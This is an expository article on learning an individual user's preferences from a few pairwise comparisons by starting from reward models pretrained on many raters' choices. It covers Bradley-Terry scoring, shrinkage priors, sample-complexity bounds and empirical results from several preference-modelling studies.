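# Learning one person's preferences from few examples with models pretrained on many people's preferences

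## What does it take to learn one person's preferences?

Personalised preference learning is the task of predicting which of two options a particular person will choose, based on that person's other choices. For example, an AI assistant has offered a new user ten pairs of suggestions, and she has picked the one she liked better from each pair. One pair was for a free weekend, and she chose a museum visit with her children over a bar crawl. Now she wants a plan for five days in Mexico, and the assistant has drafted a family holiday on the Riviera Maya and a tour of Cancún's nightlife. The task is to use her ten earlier choices to predict which plan she will choose.

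*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs like these to illustrate a method for personalising language models. Most readers will guess the Riviera Maya, and could do so from the museum alone, because they know a lot about other people. They know, for example, that someone who spends her weekends with her children often travels with them too. Without that background, her ten choices are unconnected facts, perhaps none of them about Mexico. A model might acquire the background by training on many people's choices, and then need only a few of hers.

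### From choices to scores

Each of her ten choices is a pairwise comparison, a judgement that one of two options is better. Developers of language models collect such comparisons in bulk because people can often tell good answers from bad ones even when nobody can write down a rule for doing so. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to give preferred options higher scores. They then use the scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several drafts. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

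Most reward models connect scores to choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. The formula therefore allows for people who contradict themselves, since someone who favours A by a gap of 1 will still pick B about one time in four. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is 0.31 for a choice given 73% and 1.31 for a choice given 27%.

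Some work leaves out the randomness in people's choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) treats each choice as showing which option the user values more. This is simpler, but it likely overstates how reliable people's answers are.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one question whose answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. The predicted choices are the same for both questions. The comparisons therefore don't determine how an answer to one question should score against an answer to another, but this doesn't matter when the task is to predict choices between answers to the same question.

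The formula so far has no term for the individual. A population model is a reward model fit to many people's comparisons without distinguishing between the people. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue that this amounts to assuming a single user whose preferences are everyone's average. They imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of users every time, while mixing the two answers in proportion fails every user about half the time.

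A personalised reward model scores a response A according to whose preferences it is predicting, so it computes r(A, user) instead of r(A). If 51% of people always prefer one response and 49% always prefer another, a perfect personalised model satisfies everyone. But the votes would split the same way if each person chose the first response 51% of the time, and then knowing the user wouldn't help. The possible benefit of personalisation depends on how much of the disagreement is between people, which can't be determined from vote totals alone.

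### What earlier training can teach

Before developers apply a model to a new user, they have usually trained it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Barreto and colleagues, for example, started both their population model and their personalised one from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind. Text contains plenty about how people differ, in reviews, arguments and travel diaries, and the model surely learns some of this. But the model is not trained to predict anyone's choices, and the training does not link a person's choices to one another.

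Pooled pretraining, which trains a model on large amounts of preference data that do not record who made each choice, comes closer to the task. The resulting population model is good at predicting what most people like, but it does not learn how much people like things on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can recover the average score from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ.

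A population model can score A above B even when B is ahead on average. Suppose that two people favour A by a gap of 2 each and a third favours B by a gap of 6, so that B is ahead by two thirds of a point on average. The first two pick A 88% of the time and the third almost never does, so A wins 59% of the comparisons and a population model scores it higher by about 0.36. That score hardly reflects how strongly the third person prefers B. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, observe that the standard methods often assume uniform preferences among the people who supply the comparisons, in which case this problem cannot arise.

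Multi-user pretraining uses preference data that record which comparisons came from the same rater, meaning a person whose comparisons are in the training data. An arbitrary number for each rater is enough, so the record need not identify anyone. Barreto and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both consider this a weak requirement. This seems right, since whoever collects the comparisons has this information at the time and only has to keep it.

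A result by Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, shows how much depends on that number. If a thousand people choose between the museum and the bar crawl and split evenly, there may be two firm camps. Or everyone may be torn and answer differently from day to day, or nobody may have a preference and people pick at random because the form requires an answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous two-way answers look exactly the same in all these cases, no matter how many are collected.

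Asking each person the same question twice helps distinguish a divided public, where people hold fixed but opposing preferences, from a wavering one, where each person's answers vary. In an evenly divided public, two different people disagree half the time, while one person always repeats her own answer. In a public where everyone wavers evenly, both rates of disagreement are 50%. The difference between the rates, doubled, equals the variance between people in what they tend to answer, which is the part of the disagreement that a personalised model could use. Separating wavering from indifference also requires a "no preference" option. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are related only through her taste, so someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it would look more settled than she is. Saravanan and colleagues checked the theory only on synthetic data.

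Rater labels are useful even when nobody answers the same question twice. Suppose that half of all raters choose the museum and half choose the Riviera Maya. Anonymous data contain only those two percentages, so the forecast that a new user will choose the Riviera Maya for her trip to Mexico stays at 50%, whatever she chose for her weekend. With the labels, one can also count how many raters made both choices. If 90% of the people who chose the museum also chose the Riviera Maya, a single answer from the new user, that she chose the museum for her weekend, raises the forecast from 50% to 90%.

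Of the kinds of training described here, only multi-user pretraining supplies this evidence directly. Pooled pretraining could still help indirectly. To predict the average choice, a model has to represent the options by features such as length, tone or subject. A new person's tastes may be easy to express in terms of the same features, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### Known raters and unseen users

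A model with multi-user pretraining can be tested on new choices by the raters it trained on, which Barreto and colleagues call intra-user generalisation. It can also be tested on the choices of an unseen user, a person absent from the training data who supplies only a few comparisons, the adaptation examples. They call this inter-user generalisation. It is the subject here, because it is what the new user with her ten choices needs.

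Papers do not always test their methods on new users. Barreto and colleagues point out that variational preference learning, an earlier method that could in principle serve new users, had been tested only on known raters.

A sound test on an unseen user adapts the model to some of her comparisons and scores its predictions on the rest. A gap between the results for raters and for unseen users can still partly reflect other differences between the groups, because they are different people who answered different questions. Xu and colleagues ran experiments on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers. A general reward model called Skywork V2 predicted 80.3% of the raters' choices and 76.9% of the unseen users'. Skywork V2 gives every user the same scores, so the unseen users' choices were harder to predict for reasons other than their being new.

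### How little a few answers can carry

Adaptation examples are scarce because the user has to read and compare two answers to produce each one, and she came to the assistant for something else. Research datasets reflect this. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests Meta Reward Modeling, a method for adapting to new users, on two collections of real people's judgements. In PRISM, a set of conversations between participants and language models, 1,287 people remained after filtering, with about six dialogues each. In the Reddit TLDR data, where people compare summaries, 40 people remained, with about 3,750 comparisons each. That is far more than any ordinary user would supply, so the model saw only 50 comparisons from each unseen user.

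There is also a mathematical limit on how many kinds of user a set of choices can distinguish. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so N choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, as Singh and colleagues note. For ten choices, that is 1,024.

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who either like or dislike each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 2^13, or 8,192, possible users. Ten binary answers sort them into at most 1,024 groups, so a model cannot tell apart the users within a group, which has at least eight members on average. Identifying one user with certainty would take at least 13 answers. A model doesn't have to identify the user to predict well, though, since members of the same group may agree on most further choices.

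An answer reaches the limit of one bit only if the population splits evenly on the question and nobody answers at random. When nine people in ten give the same answer, the average answer carries 0.47 bits. Randomness can reduce the information more than an uneven split does. If half the population favours A by a gap of 1 and the other half favours B by a gap of 1, a single answer carries only 0.16 bits about which half a person belongs to. Ten such answers, even on ten unrelated questions, carry at most 1.6 bits, enough to separate about three equally common kinds of user. Any other information the model needs about the person must come from its earlier training, which is the basic argument for using other people's preferences.

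### Pairwise accuracy and win rate

The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that the model predicts correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. The upper limit is often well below 100%, because a person who favours one option by a gap of 1 will still pick the other in 27% of cases, and no model can predict which cases those will be.

A personalised model's pairwise accuracy means little without the population model's accuracy on the same comparisons. Xu and colleagues report both for several datasets. The population model reached 89.0% on unseen users in PersonalLLM and 63.2% in HelpSteer2, both of which use simulated users. A personalised model with 85% accuracy would therefore be worse than the population model on PersonalLLM, but much better than the best method on HelpSteer2, which reached 71.2%. The result also depends on how accuracy is averaged,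 because pooling all comparisons gives people with long records more weight than averaging each person's accuracy does.

A personalised model may outperform the population model just because it learned the general taste better, even if it learned little about the individual. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) checks for this by scoring each user's comparisons twice, first with the preferences the model fitted to that user and then with those it fitted to other users. The difference between the two scores is the gain from personalisation.

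Another measure is win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a system's answer to a rival system's. Singh and colleagues ran such comparisons with 50 real people, who first chose between pairs of given answers and then judged new answers to 11 questions. Their personalised model won 68% of the time against an ordinary language model and 72% against a version fine-tuned on the preference data without personalisation. Win rate depends on the rival, so two excellent systems would each score about 50% against each other. It also depends on the judge, who may be the user or, for simulated users, another language model working from a description of the user.

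The same method had a pairwise accuracy of 82.8% on PRISM. This figure can't be compared with the 68% win rate, because they measure different things. Pairwise accuracy is how often the model recognises which of two existing answers a person preferred, while the win rate is how often it writes an answer that a person prefers to a particular rival's. Singh and colleagues could not measure a win rate on PRISM, because its survey contains too little information about each participant for anyone to judge new answers on that participant's behalf.

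Methods with higher pairwise accuracy may not produce better answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) ranks methods by the accuracy of their reward models, then by their performance when those reward models steer a language model's choice of words. The agreement between the two rankings was between 0.08 and 0.31, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some methods that differed by 20 percentage points in accuracy performed almost identically when steering the language model.

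## Why can other people's preferences reduce the examples needed?

Other people's preferences can help only if knowing the user improves the assistant's choices. Suppose that 60% of people choose A over B nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose B nine times in ten. An assistant that gives everyone A matches the user's choice 58% of the time (54% from the larger group and 4% from the smaller), and no other single choice does better. An assistant that knows each user's group can match the user's choice 90% of the time. If every person instead chose A 58% of the time, knowing the user would not improve on giving everyone A.

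Barreto and colleagues describe the general case as a game. A player picks A or B, then meets a random user, and wins if the user makes the same choice. If p is a user's probability of choosing A, the player's best policy is to pick whichever option wins on average. A player who meets the user before picking does at least as well:

average of max(p, 1 − p) ≥ max(average p, 1 − average p)

This must be true, because the informed player could ignore what she knows. The two sides are equal when everyone prefers the same option, even if some people prefer it more strongly than others. If the smaller group chose A six times in ten, both players would always pick A and win 78% of the time. Knowing the user would improve the predicted probabilities but would never change the choice.

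A measure of how much people differ can therefore overstate the benefit of personalisation. In the original example, two different people disagree 48.7% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. The formula of Saravanan and colleagues uses the gap between those rates to measure lasting differences between people. In the changed example, the rates are 34.3% and 30%, so lasting differences remain, but nobody would be happier with B.

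### Starting from what the raters chose

An assistant usually has to infer a user's group from her answers. Before she answers anything, it has a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each group based on what it learned from raters. In the original example, the prior probability that she belongs to the group that favours B is 40%. If she chooses B once, that probability rises to 86%. Among all people, 36% belong to that group and choose B, while 6% belong to the other group and choose B, so 36 of every 42 people who choose B belong to the group that favours it.

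If the next question divides the groups in the same way, predicting that she will repeat her first choice is right 82% of the time. One answer is enough for three quarters of the possible improvement from 58% to 90%. After three answers, accuracy is 88%.

These calculations use a lot of information that didn't come from her: the number of groups, their sizes, how consistently each one answers, and the fact that the second question divides people along the same line as the first. Given all this, the assistant only has to learn which of the two groups she belongs to, which takes less than one bit of information.

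Most tastes vary by degree. Suppose that people differ in how strongly they prefer short answers, with variance τ² around the population average, and that each answer gives a noisy reading of one person's taste, with variance s². If both follow the normal distribution, the best estimate after n answers lies between the population average and the average of her own readings. The weight on her own readings is

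τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, and market researchers have long used it in hierarchical Bayes models. A pairwise comparison is a less precise measurement than the formula assumes, but the same logic applies.

Suppose τ² = 1, s² = 4, and a user's taste is 3 units from the average. If her readings average exactly 3, the estimate is 1.5 after four answers and 2.25 after twelve. The table compares the expected squared error with and without the prior.

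| Answers | Weight on her own readings | Estimate for the user at 3 | Error without a prior | Error with the prior, averaged over everyone | Error with the prior, for the user at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

On average, the prior reduces the error exactly as much as four extra answers would, from 4/n to 4/(n + 4). In general, it is equivalent to s²/τ² extra answers, however many the user gives. The prior helps most when the user has given few answers. It reduces the error from 4 to 0.8 after one answer, but only from about 0.11 to 0.10 after 36. It also replaces more answers when people are more alike. With τ² = 0.25 it would replace 16 answers, but there would be less reason to personalise, since guessing the average for everyone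 would have an error of only 0.25.

The user at 3 does worse with the prior in every row. After four answers, the prior helps people within about 1.7 units of the average, who make up 92% of the population, and hurts the other 8%. It also hurts a minority in the two-group example. After one answer, the assistant predicts 82% of choices correctly in both groups. After two, if a user has chosen A once and B once, the answers cancel out and the assistant goes back to predicting the majority's favourite. Its accuracy rises to 89% for the larger group but falls to 75% for the smaller. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, to 83%, so reporting only the average would hide the smaller group's loss.

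### How many raters does the prior need?

Of the parts of the prior, pooled pretraining comes closest to supplying the population average. Multi-user pretraining is needed to learn the other parts, which are τ² and which answers help predict a person's answers to which other questions.

Barreto and colleagues analyse how much of this data a personalised model needs. They draw m raters at random and collect n comparisons from each. They then ask how far a model's average penalty on those comparisons can be from its average penalty over the whole population, unseen users included. With the penalty rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap for any one fixed model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than

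(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance within raters, or how much the penalty changes from one comparison to the next for the same person. B is the variance between raters, or how much people's average penalties differ. The factor g depends on how confident the guarantee must be, and is about 3.7 for a guarantee that holds 95% of the time.

The number of comparisons per rater, n, divides only W. Asking each rater more questions therefore reduces the effect of chance in which questions she got, but only adding raters reduces the effect of chance in who the raters were. For large m, the bound is roughly √(2g(W/n + B)/m), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

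For example, let W = 0.09 and B = 0.01, with 95% confidence. A hundred raters with ten comparisons each give a bound of 0.052. Unlimited comparisons from the same hundred raters would lower the bound only to 0.042. A thousand raters with one comparison each give 0.028, using the same total number of comparisons as the first case. For a fixed budget of comparisons, the bound is always lowest with one comparison per rater (n = 1), so Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling as many raters as there are comparisons, though they note that this may not be feasible.

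That bound holds for a model chosen in advance, but training picks the best-fitting model from a large class, and the larger the class, the more likely it is that some bad model fits by luck. A second bound accounts for this by adding to g the logarithm of the class's size, which is the number of models needed to approximate every member. A class of personalised models is larger than the class of population models it contains. If everyone has the same tastes, the extra models are no better and the bound generally gets worse, so personalisation could need more data to reach the same result. But if people disagree, the best personalised model may be good enough to outweigh the larger logarithm.

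### Is one comparison per rater enough?

Following literally the advice to collect one comparison per rater would remove the evidence that a personalised model needs. If each rater answers only once, no two labels come from the same person, so rater IDs add no information.

This is consistent with the bound, which limits the gap between measured and true error, not the error itself. A model that treats everyone alike can have a small gap and still be wrong about half the population. The second bound also depends on the size of the class. If each person has their own free parameters, the class grows with the population. For a class with no restrictions, the limit that Barreto and colleagues prove on the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to the number of people. The bound is therefore informative only if the model restricts how people can differ, or if the population is small enough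 that sampling with replacement keeps drawing the same raters.

Barreto and colleagues' treatment of unseen users requires more than one comparison per person. To apply the bound to these users, they make adaptation part of the model, which fits a user's parameters to several of her comparisons and then predicts another. If the model works this way in training, each rater must also supply adaptation examples. With ten of these, "one example per rater" means eleven comparisons.

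Two answers per person to a single question are enough to show how much people differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also uses a second comparison from the same person, but to make an approximate correction that brings a population model closer to people's average scores.

However, learning about one question at a time takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer will personalise a question only if lasting disagreement exceeds some threshold, and the true value is 0.2 away from that threshold. For 95% confidence in the right decision, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 3,800 people to answer the question twice, along with other data. In their simulations, at most 64 repeats were enough, but even that is a lot to collect for every question. A personalised model avoids this by assuming that a few shared features explain people's differences on all questions.

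*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many examples per person are needed to learn such features. In its model, each item has d measured properties, which a shared linear map reduces to k features. Each person accepts or rejects items using their own weights on the features and their own cut-off. If people never contradict themselves, k + 2 examples from each are enough to learn the map, but k + 1 are not, unless one makes assumptions about which items people see.

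Suppose a single candidate feature arranges all items on a scale, and each person accepts the items on one side of her cut-off. Any two answers fit any scale, because a cut-off can always be placed to match them. Three answers can show that the scale is wrong for a person, if she accepts the highest and lowest of the three items and rejects the one in between. The method chooses the scale that gives the fewest people inconsistent answers. This works even when no single person has given enough answers to predict her choices well.

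Using so few examples per person requires data from many people. The number of people that Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove sufficient grows exponentially with k. For five features and an error of 0.1, one factor in their formula exceeds three billion, ignoring constants. The formula gives an upper limit, so fewer people may be enough. With more examples from each person, the required number of people grows only polynomially, so collecting the minimum from each rater is probably a poor use of a budget.

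A new person also has to supply more examples than a rater. Estimating her preferences accurately takes on the order of k/ε² examples, where k is the number of features and ε is the acceptable error. With five features and an error of 0.1, she would need to give about 500 examples, while each rater gives seven. These are worst-case figures for accept-or-reject judgements, and real users' preferences may be much easier to estimate. Still, the figures show that a model can learn how people differ even when each person gives far too few examples to estimate their own preferences.

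Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, reach a more pessimistic result for pairwise comparisons. They use the ideal point model, in which items are points in a d-dimensional space and each user prefers whichever item is closer to her own ideal point. The task is to learn the measure of distance, which all users share. If the items are in general position, meaning roughly that they have no special alignment, then d or fewer comparisons per user give no information about the shared measure, even with infinitely many users and even if they report exactly how much closer one item is than the other.

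The proof works by counting unknowns. Each new user contributes at most d equations but adds d unknowns, the coordinates of her ideal point. Whatever measure of distance one proposes, each user has an ideal point that fits her answers, so adding users doesn't help. Language models represent text in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so few users would give enough comparisons.

An exception occurs when many of the items lie in low-dimensional subspaces, which might correspond to product categories. Each user can then help determine the distances within one subspace. Wang and colleagues show how to combine the results into the full distance measure, and they tested the method on synthetic data.

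### Fewer unknowns per person

The other way to reduce the examples needed is to restrict what users' ideal points can be. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses ideal points, but assumes that each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes that everyone shares. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the model then has to learn K weights instead of D coordinates, where D is the number of dimensions of the space.

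With enough raters, on the order of D² for D dimensions, the number of comparisons needed from each rater is roughly proportional to K, the number of prototypes. In an earlier analysis without prototypes, it was roughly proportional to D. With 1,000 dimensions and five prototypes, this reduces the comparisons needed per rater by a factor of about 200.

For an unseen user, Chen and colleagues bound how much worse the learned model does than the best possible shared model with ideal weights for each person. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and writing m for the number of raters and n for the comparisons from each person, the bound is

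√((D² + DK²)/m) + √(K/n)

The part with m comes from learning the shared space and prototypes, which uses the raters' comparisons. The part with n comes from placing the new user in that space, and it depends on K and not on D. This is the clearest mathematical form of the argument for using other people's preferences, because the part of the problem that needs the most data moves from the user to the raters. However, the theorem assumes that raters and unseen users each make the same number of comparisons, so it doesn't support collecting one comparison from each rater and twenty from each new user.

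The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The shared map must be linear, the items in each comparison must be drawn at random from the surface of a sphere, and the unseen user must come from the same population as the raters. PRISM also has too few raters to meet the theorem's condition. With 1,000 dimensions, D² is a million, and PRISM has fewer than 1,300 people. The condition is sufficient, so the method may work with far fewer raters, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

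In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries, most simulated users preferred longer summaries and the rest preferred shorter ones. With ten comparisons from each unseen user, the model predicted 91.6% of their choices, compared with 92.8% for raters. This agrees with the theory, but ten comparisons are plenty for learning only whether someone prefers long or short summaries.

### When the prior misleads

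The user at 3 in the shrinkage example had unusual tastes, but her estimate would eventually become accurate because the weight on her own answers approaches 1. How long this takes depends on how rare people like her are under the prior. If the group favouring B were 1% of the population instead of 40%, a first choice of B would raise the probability that she belonged to it to only 8%. A second would raise it to 45%, and the assistant would not expect her to choose B again until after a third.

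A model that treats each user as a mixture of prototypes can't learn preferences that no mixture represents, however many answers the user gives. If one prototype represents a preference for long summaries and the other a preference for short ones, a mixture can represent a user who likes medium-length summaries but not one who mostly cares about humour. Her answers can change only the weight on each prototype, and neither prototype represents an interest in humour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't generalise to users outside the range of the prototypes, and suggest adding new prototypes over time.

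The raters may also come from a different population than the new users. Suppose that the new users in the shrinkage example vary as much as the raters did, but their average is 2 units from the raters' average. After four answers each, using the prior gives an average squared error of 1.5, compared with 1 if the assistant had ignored the raters. The prior increases the expected error even for people who are typical of their own group. A developer can't detect this by testing on held-out raters, because they come from the original population.

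Finally, the data may understate how much people differ. Developers often give raters detailed instructions about what makes an answer good, and some keep only the raters who follow them well. Chen and colleagues describe this happening with the Reddit summaries, where the researchers kept raters who agreed with them often enough. The training set of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, has 12,487 cases in which different people judged the same pair, and they disagreed in only 701 of them, or 5.6%. A model that learned τ² from such data would treat people as nearly all alike and give a new user's own answers too little weight.

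## Does training on pooled preferences save examples later?

Websites hold far more preference data than any laboratory could pay for, but much of it consists of vote totals that don't show who voted, so it can support only pooled pretraining. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used this kind of pretraining to reduce the number of new comparisons they would need to collect from people.

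The AI company Anthropic trained reward models in two stages. A model first learned to predict text. Researchers then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller set of comparisons collected for the purpose. Askell and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, added a stage between these two, which they called preference model pretraining. It used millions of comparisons derived from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The final stage then used only thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons.

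### Turning votes into comparisons

Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the asker can mark one as accepted. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with six upvotes scores 4, the same as an unaccepted answer with 14, so acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the votes. They then drew pairs of answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, which gave 5.8 million training comparisons.

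For Reddit, they paired comments that followed the same discussion and labelled the one with more upvotes as better, which gave another 1.1 million pairs. Wikipedia has no votes, so they used edits that its editors had undone as suspected vandalism. Pairing each damaged passage with the restored one gave 1.4 million more.

Few of these labels come from one person comparing two options. Fourteen people may have upvoted one answer and six another without anyone comparing the two, and some may have upvoted both. A vandalism label does come from a single editor, but almost any reader would agree with it. The data therefore contain information about what people agree on, but almost none about an individual reader's taste.

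### What the extra stage gained

Askell and colleagues tested the extra stage on seven datasets. In one, trained workers compared summaries of the same article. In another, HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a description. The other five concern ethics, for example whether an action is morally acceptable. Only the summaries, and perhaps an ethics dataset that ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are, involve preferences in the ordinary sense. The average over all seven therefore measures something broader than learning people's tastes.

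The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After 500 fine-tuning comparisons, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models above roughly one billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. After 5,000 comparisons, the large models still benefited, but less. Askell and colleagues showed the gains only as curves. This pattern matches the shrinkage example, in which information from other people helped most when the new data were scarce.

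The gain depended on also training the models, during the extra stage, to predict the better text of each pair word by word. Without this word prediction, a model learned faster from its first few fine-tuning comparisons but ended up worse than a model that had skipped the stage. Word prediction alone made little difference. Askell and colleagues suspect that training only on comparisons teaches shortcuts, such as judging a text by its length, which don't carry over to other datasets.

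### Ranked or binary comparisons

The form of the comparisons also mattered. In the ranked form, the model learned to score answer A above answer B. The binary form turned each ranked pair into two comparisons. The model learned to score A higher after the word "good" than after "bad", and B higher after "bad" than after "good". The binary form transferred better, by about five percentage points of accuracy after 500 fine-tuning comparisons and two points after 5,000.

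This surprised some of the researchers, since reward models are meant to rank things. Their explanation is that a model trained on one ranking has to unlearn it when the next dataset ranks things differently. To test this, they ranked 676 two-letter symbols arbitrarily and pretrained models on copies of the ranking with 10 to 640 random swaps. They then fine-tuned each model on the original ranking. Models pretrained with more swaps learned more slowly, and with enough swaps they did worse than a model with no pretraining.

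No people took part in that experiment, but it suggests that pooled pretraining could increase the number of examples needed for someone whose taste differs enough from the pool's.

### From general feedback to particular tastes

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made the extra stage a fixed part of their procedure. All their reward models went through it before learning from crowdworkers' choices between an assistant's answers. Because none skipped it, their results don't show how much it contributed, but they do show how quickly accuracy rises afterwards. For choices of the more helpful answer, accuracy was roughly

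0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of fine-tuning comparisons. If the logarithm is the natural one, each doubling of D adds about one percentage point, and going from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000 adds about four. The crowdworkers were real people, but the formula describes accuracy on all their choices together.

Bai and colleagues also compared labels on about 320 pairs of answers. The largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. The sample was small, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unrepresentative. Training on many people's choices may average out their individual errors and quirks, which could explain the result. Such averaging helps predict a shared judgement, but it would also remove the quirks that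 a personalised model needs to keep.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, applied the approach to particular tastes, using simulated users. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host, and added an ordinary answer to each question. The manager's reward model was trained to score the manager's answer above the other four, and likewise for the other professions. Each model was trained first on text prediction, then on general comparisons, and finally on comparisons for one profession.

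The general stage used about 91,000 human judgements collected by Bai and colleagues. In models starting from LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters, it raised average accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%. The researcher's model gained most, from 73.9% to 80.9%, and the talk-show host's gained least, from 85.3% to 88.3%. Adding two more general datasets lowered the average to 82.2%.

Fine-tuning for one profession also made the models worse at general comparisons. Cheng and colleagues largely prevented this by also training the models to predict the preferred answers during the last stage, which lowered accuracy on the professions by only 0.2 points. Preserving general performance matters for personalisation because someone with unusual tastes still wants answers that are correct and on topic.

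These simulated tastes were much easier to learn than a real person's. Each question had four comparisons, about 52,000 in total, and the preferred answer always had the same style. The models may have learned mainly to recognise ChatGPT's imitation of a poet. The experiment shows that general preferences are a useful starting point for a narrower task, but it doesn't show how few examples the narrower task needs.

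### Fifteen million comparisons

The studies from 2021 to 2023 used models and pools that are small by current standards. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange.

They chose Stack Exchange after training a separate model on 800,000 comparisons from each of several forums. The Stack Exchange model predicted 62.8% of the choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board did just as well, at 62.9%. Votes on mathematics answers can hardly reveal much about people's tastes in conversation, so that model's predictions probably relied on general signs of quality, such as whether an answer is correct and complete.

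The results of scaling up support this reading. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the average penalty fell by a steady proportion each time the training data doubled. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the largest model also improved steadily, while the smallest did not improve on any. But on tests of subjective preference, more training data did not help at any model size. These tests used the choices of Chatbot Arena's visitors, judgements by trained annotators in HelpSteer2, and judgements by GPT-4. (HelpSteer2 has its original human labels here, unlike in the results of Xu and colleagues, which used simulated users.)

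Length explains part of this. Early in training, the model agreed with the votes 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Further training mostly raised the second figure, so the model relied less on length. This lowered its score with judges who like long answers.

In an experiment by Wang, Lin and colleagues, more pretraining helped match one simulated judge's taste long after it had stopped helping with another's. They had the 72-billion-parameter model pick the best of 256 drafts at different points in its training. In Arena Hard, where the judge is a language model instructed to value concise answers, the picks kept improving until about 10 million training comparisons. In AlpacaEval, where the judge has no such instruction and tends to favour longer answers, the picks were best after only 0.6 million.

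More training data did not improve the subjective results, even after they were adjusted for length and formatting. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the forum's preferences conflict with the judges' in other ways, and point out that people disagree about what makes an answer good. That is plausible, but their tests don't record who made each choice, so they can't separate lasting differences between people from inconsistent answers.

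### Fine-tuning after the larger pool

Wang, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on three public datasets and compared the results with those of models trained without the forum stage. The table gives the largest model's accuracy without and with that stage, after their adjustment for length and formatting.

| What the model had to predict | 7,000 fine-tuning comparisons | 100,000 | 800,000 |
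|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by Chatbot Arena visitors | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness | 77.8% → 78.5% | 79.8% → 81.7% | 79.3% → 80.9% |
| Which mathematics answer is correct | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Which program is correct | 70.5% → 78.8% | 75.0% → 79.5% | 82.3% → 82.4% |
| Which answer contains a planted flaw | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

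The gains are largest on tasks with a right answer when fine-tuning data are scarce. For real people's choices, the forum stage adds just under two percentage points with 7,000 or 100,000 fine-tuning comparisons, and less than one with 800,000. Wang, Lin and colleagues report gains above 10% on some tests, but these are relative gains. One of them, in mathematics, is a rise from 69.9% to 77.2%, or 7.3 percentage points.

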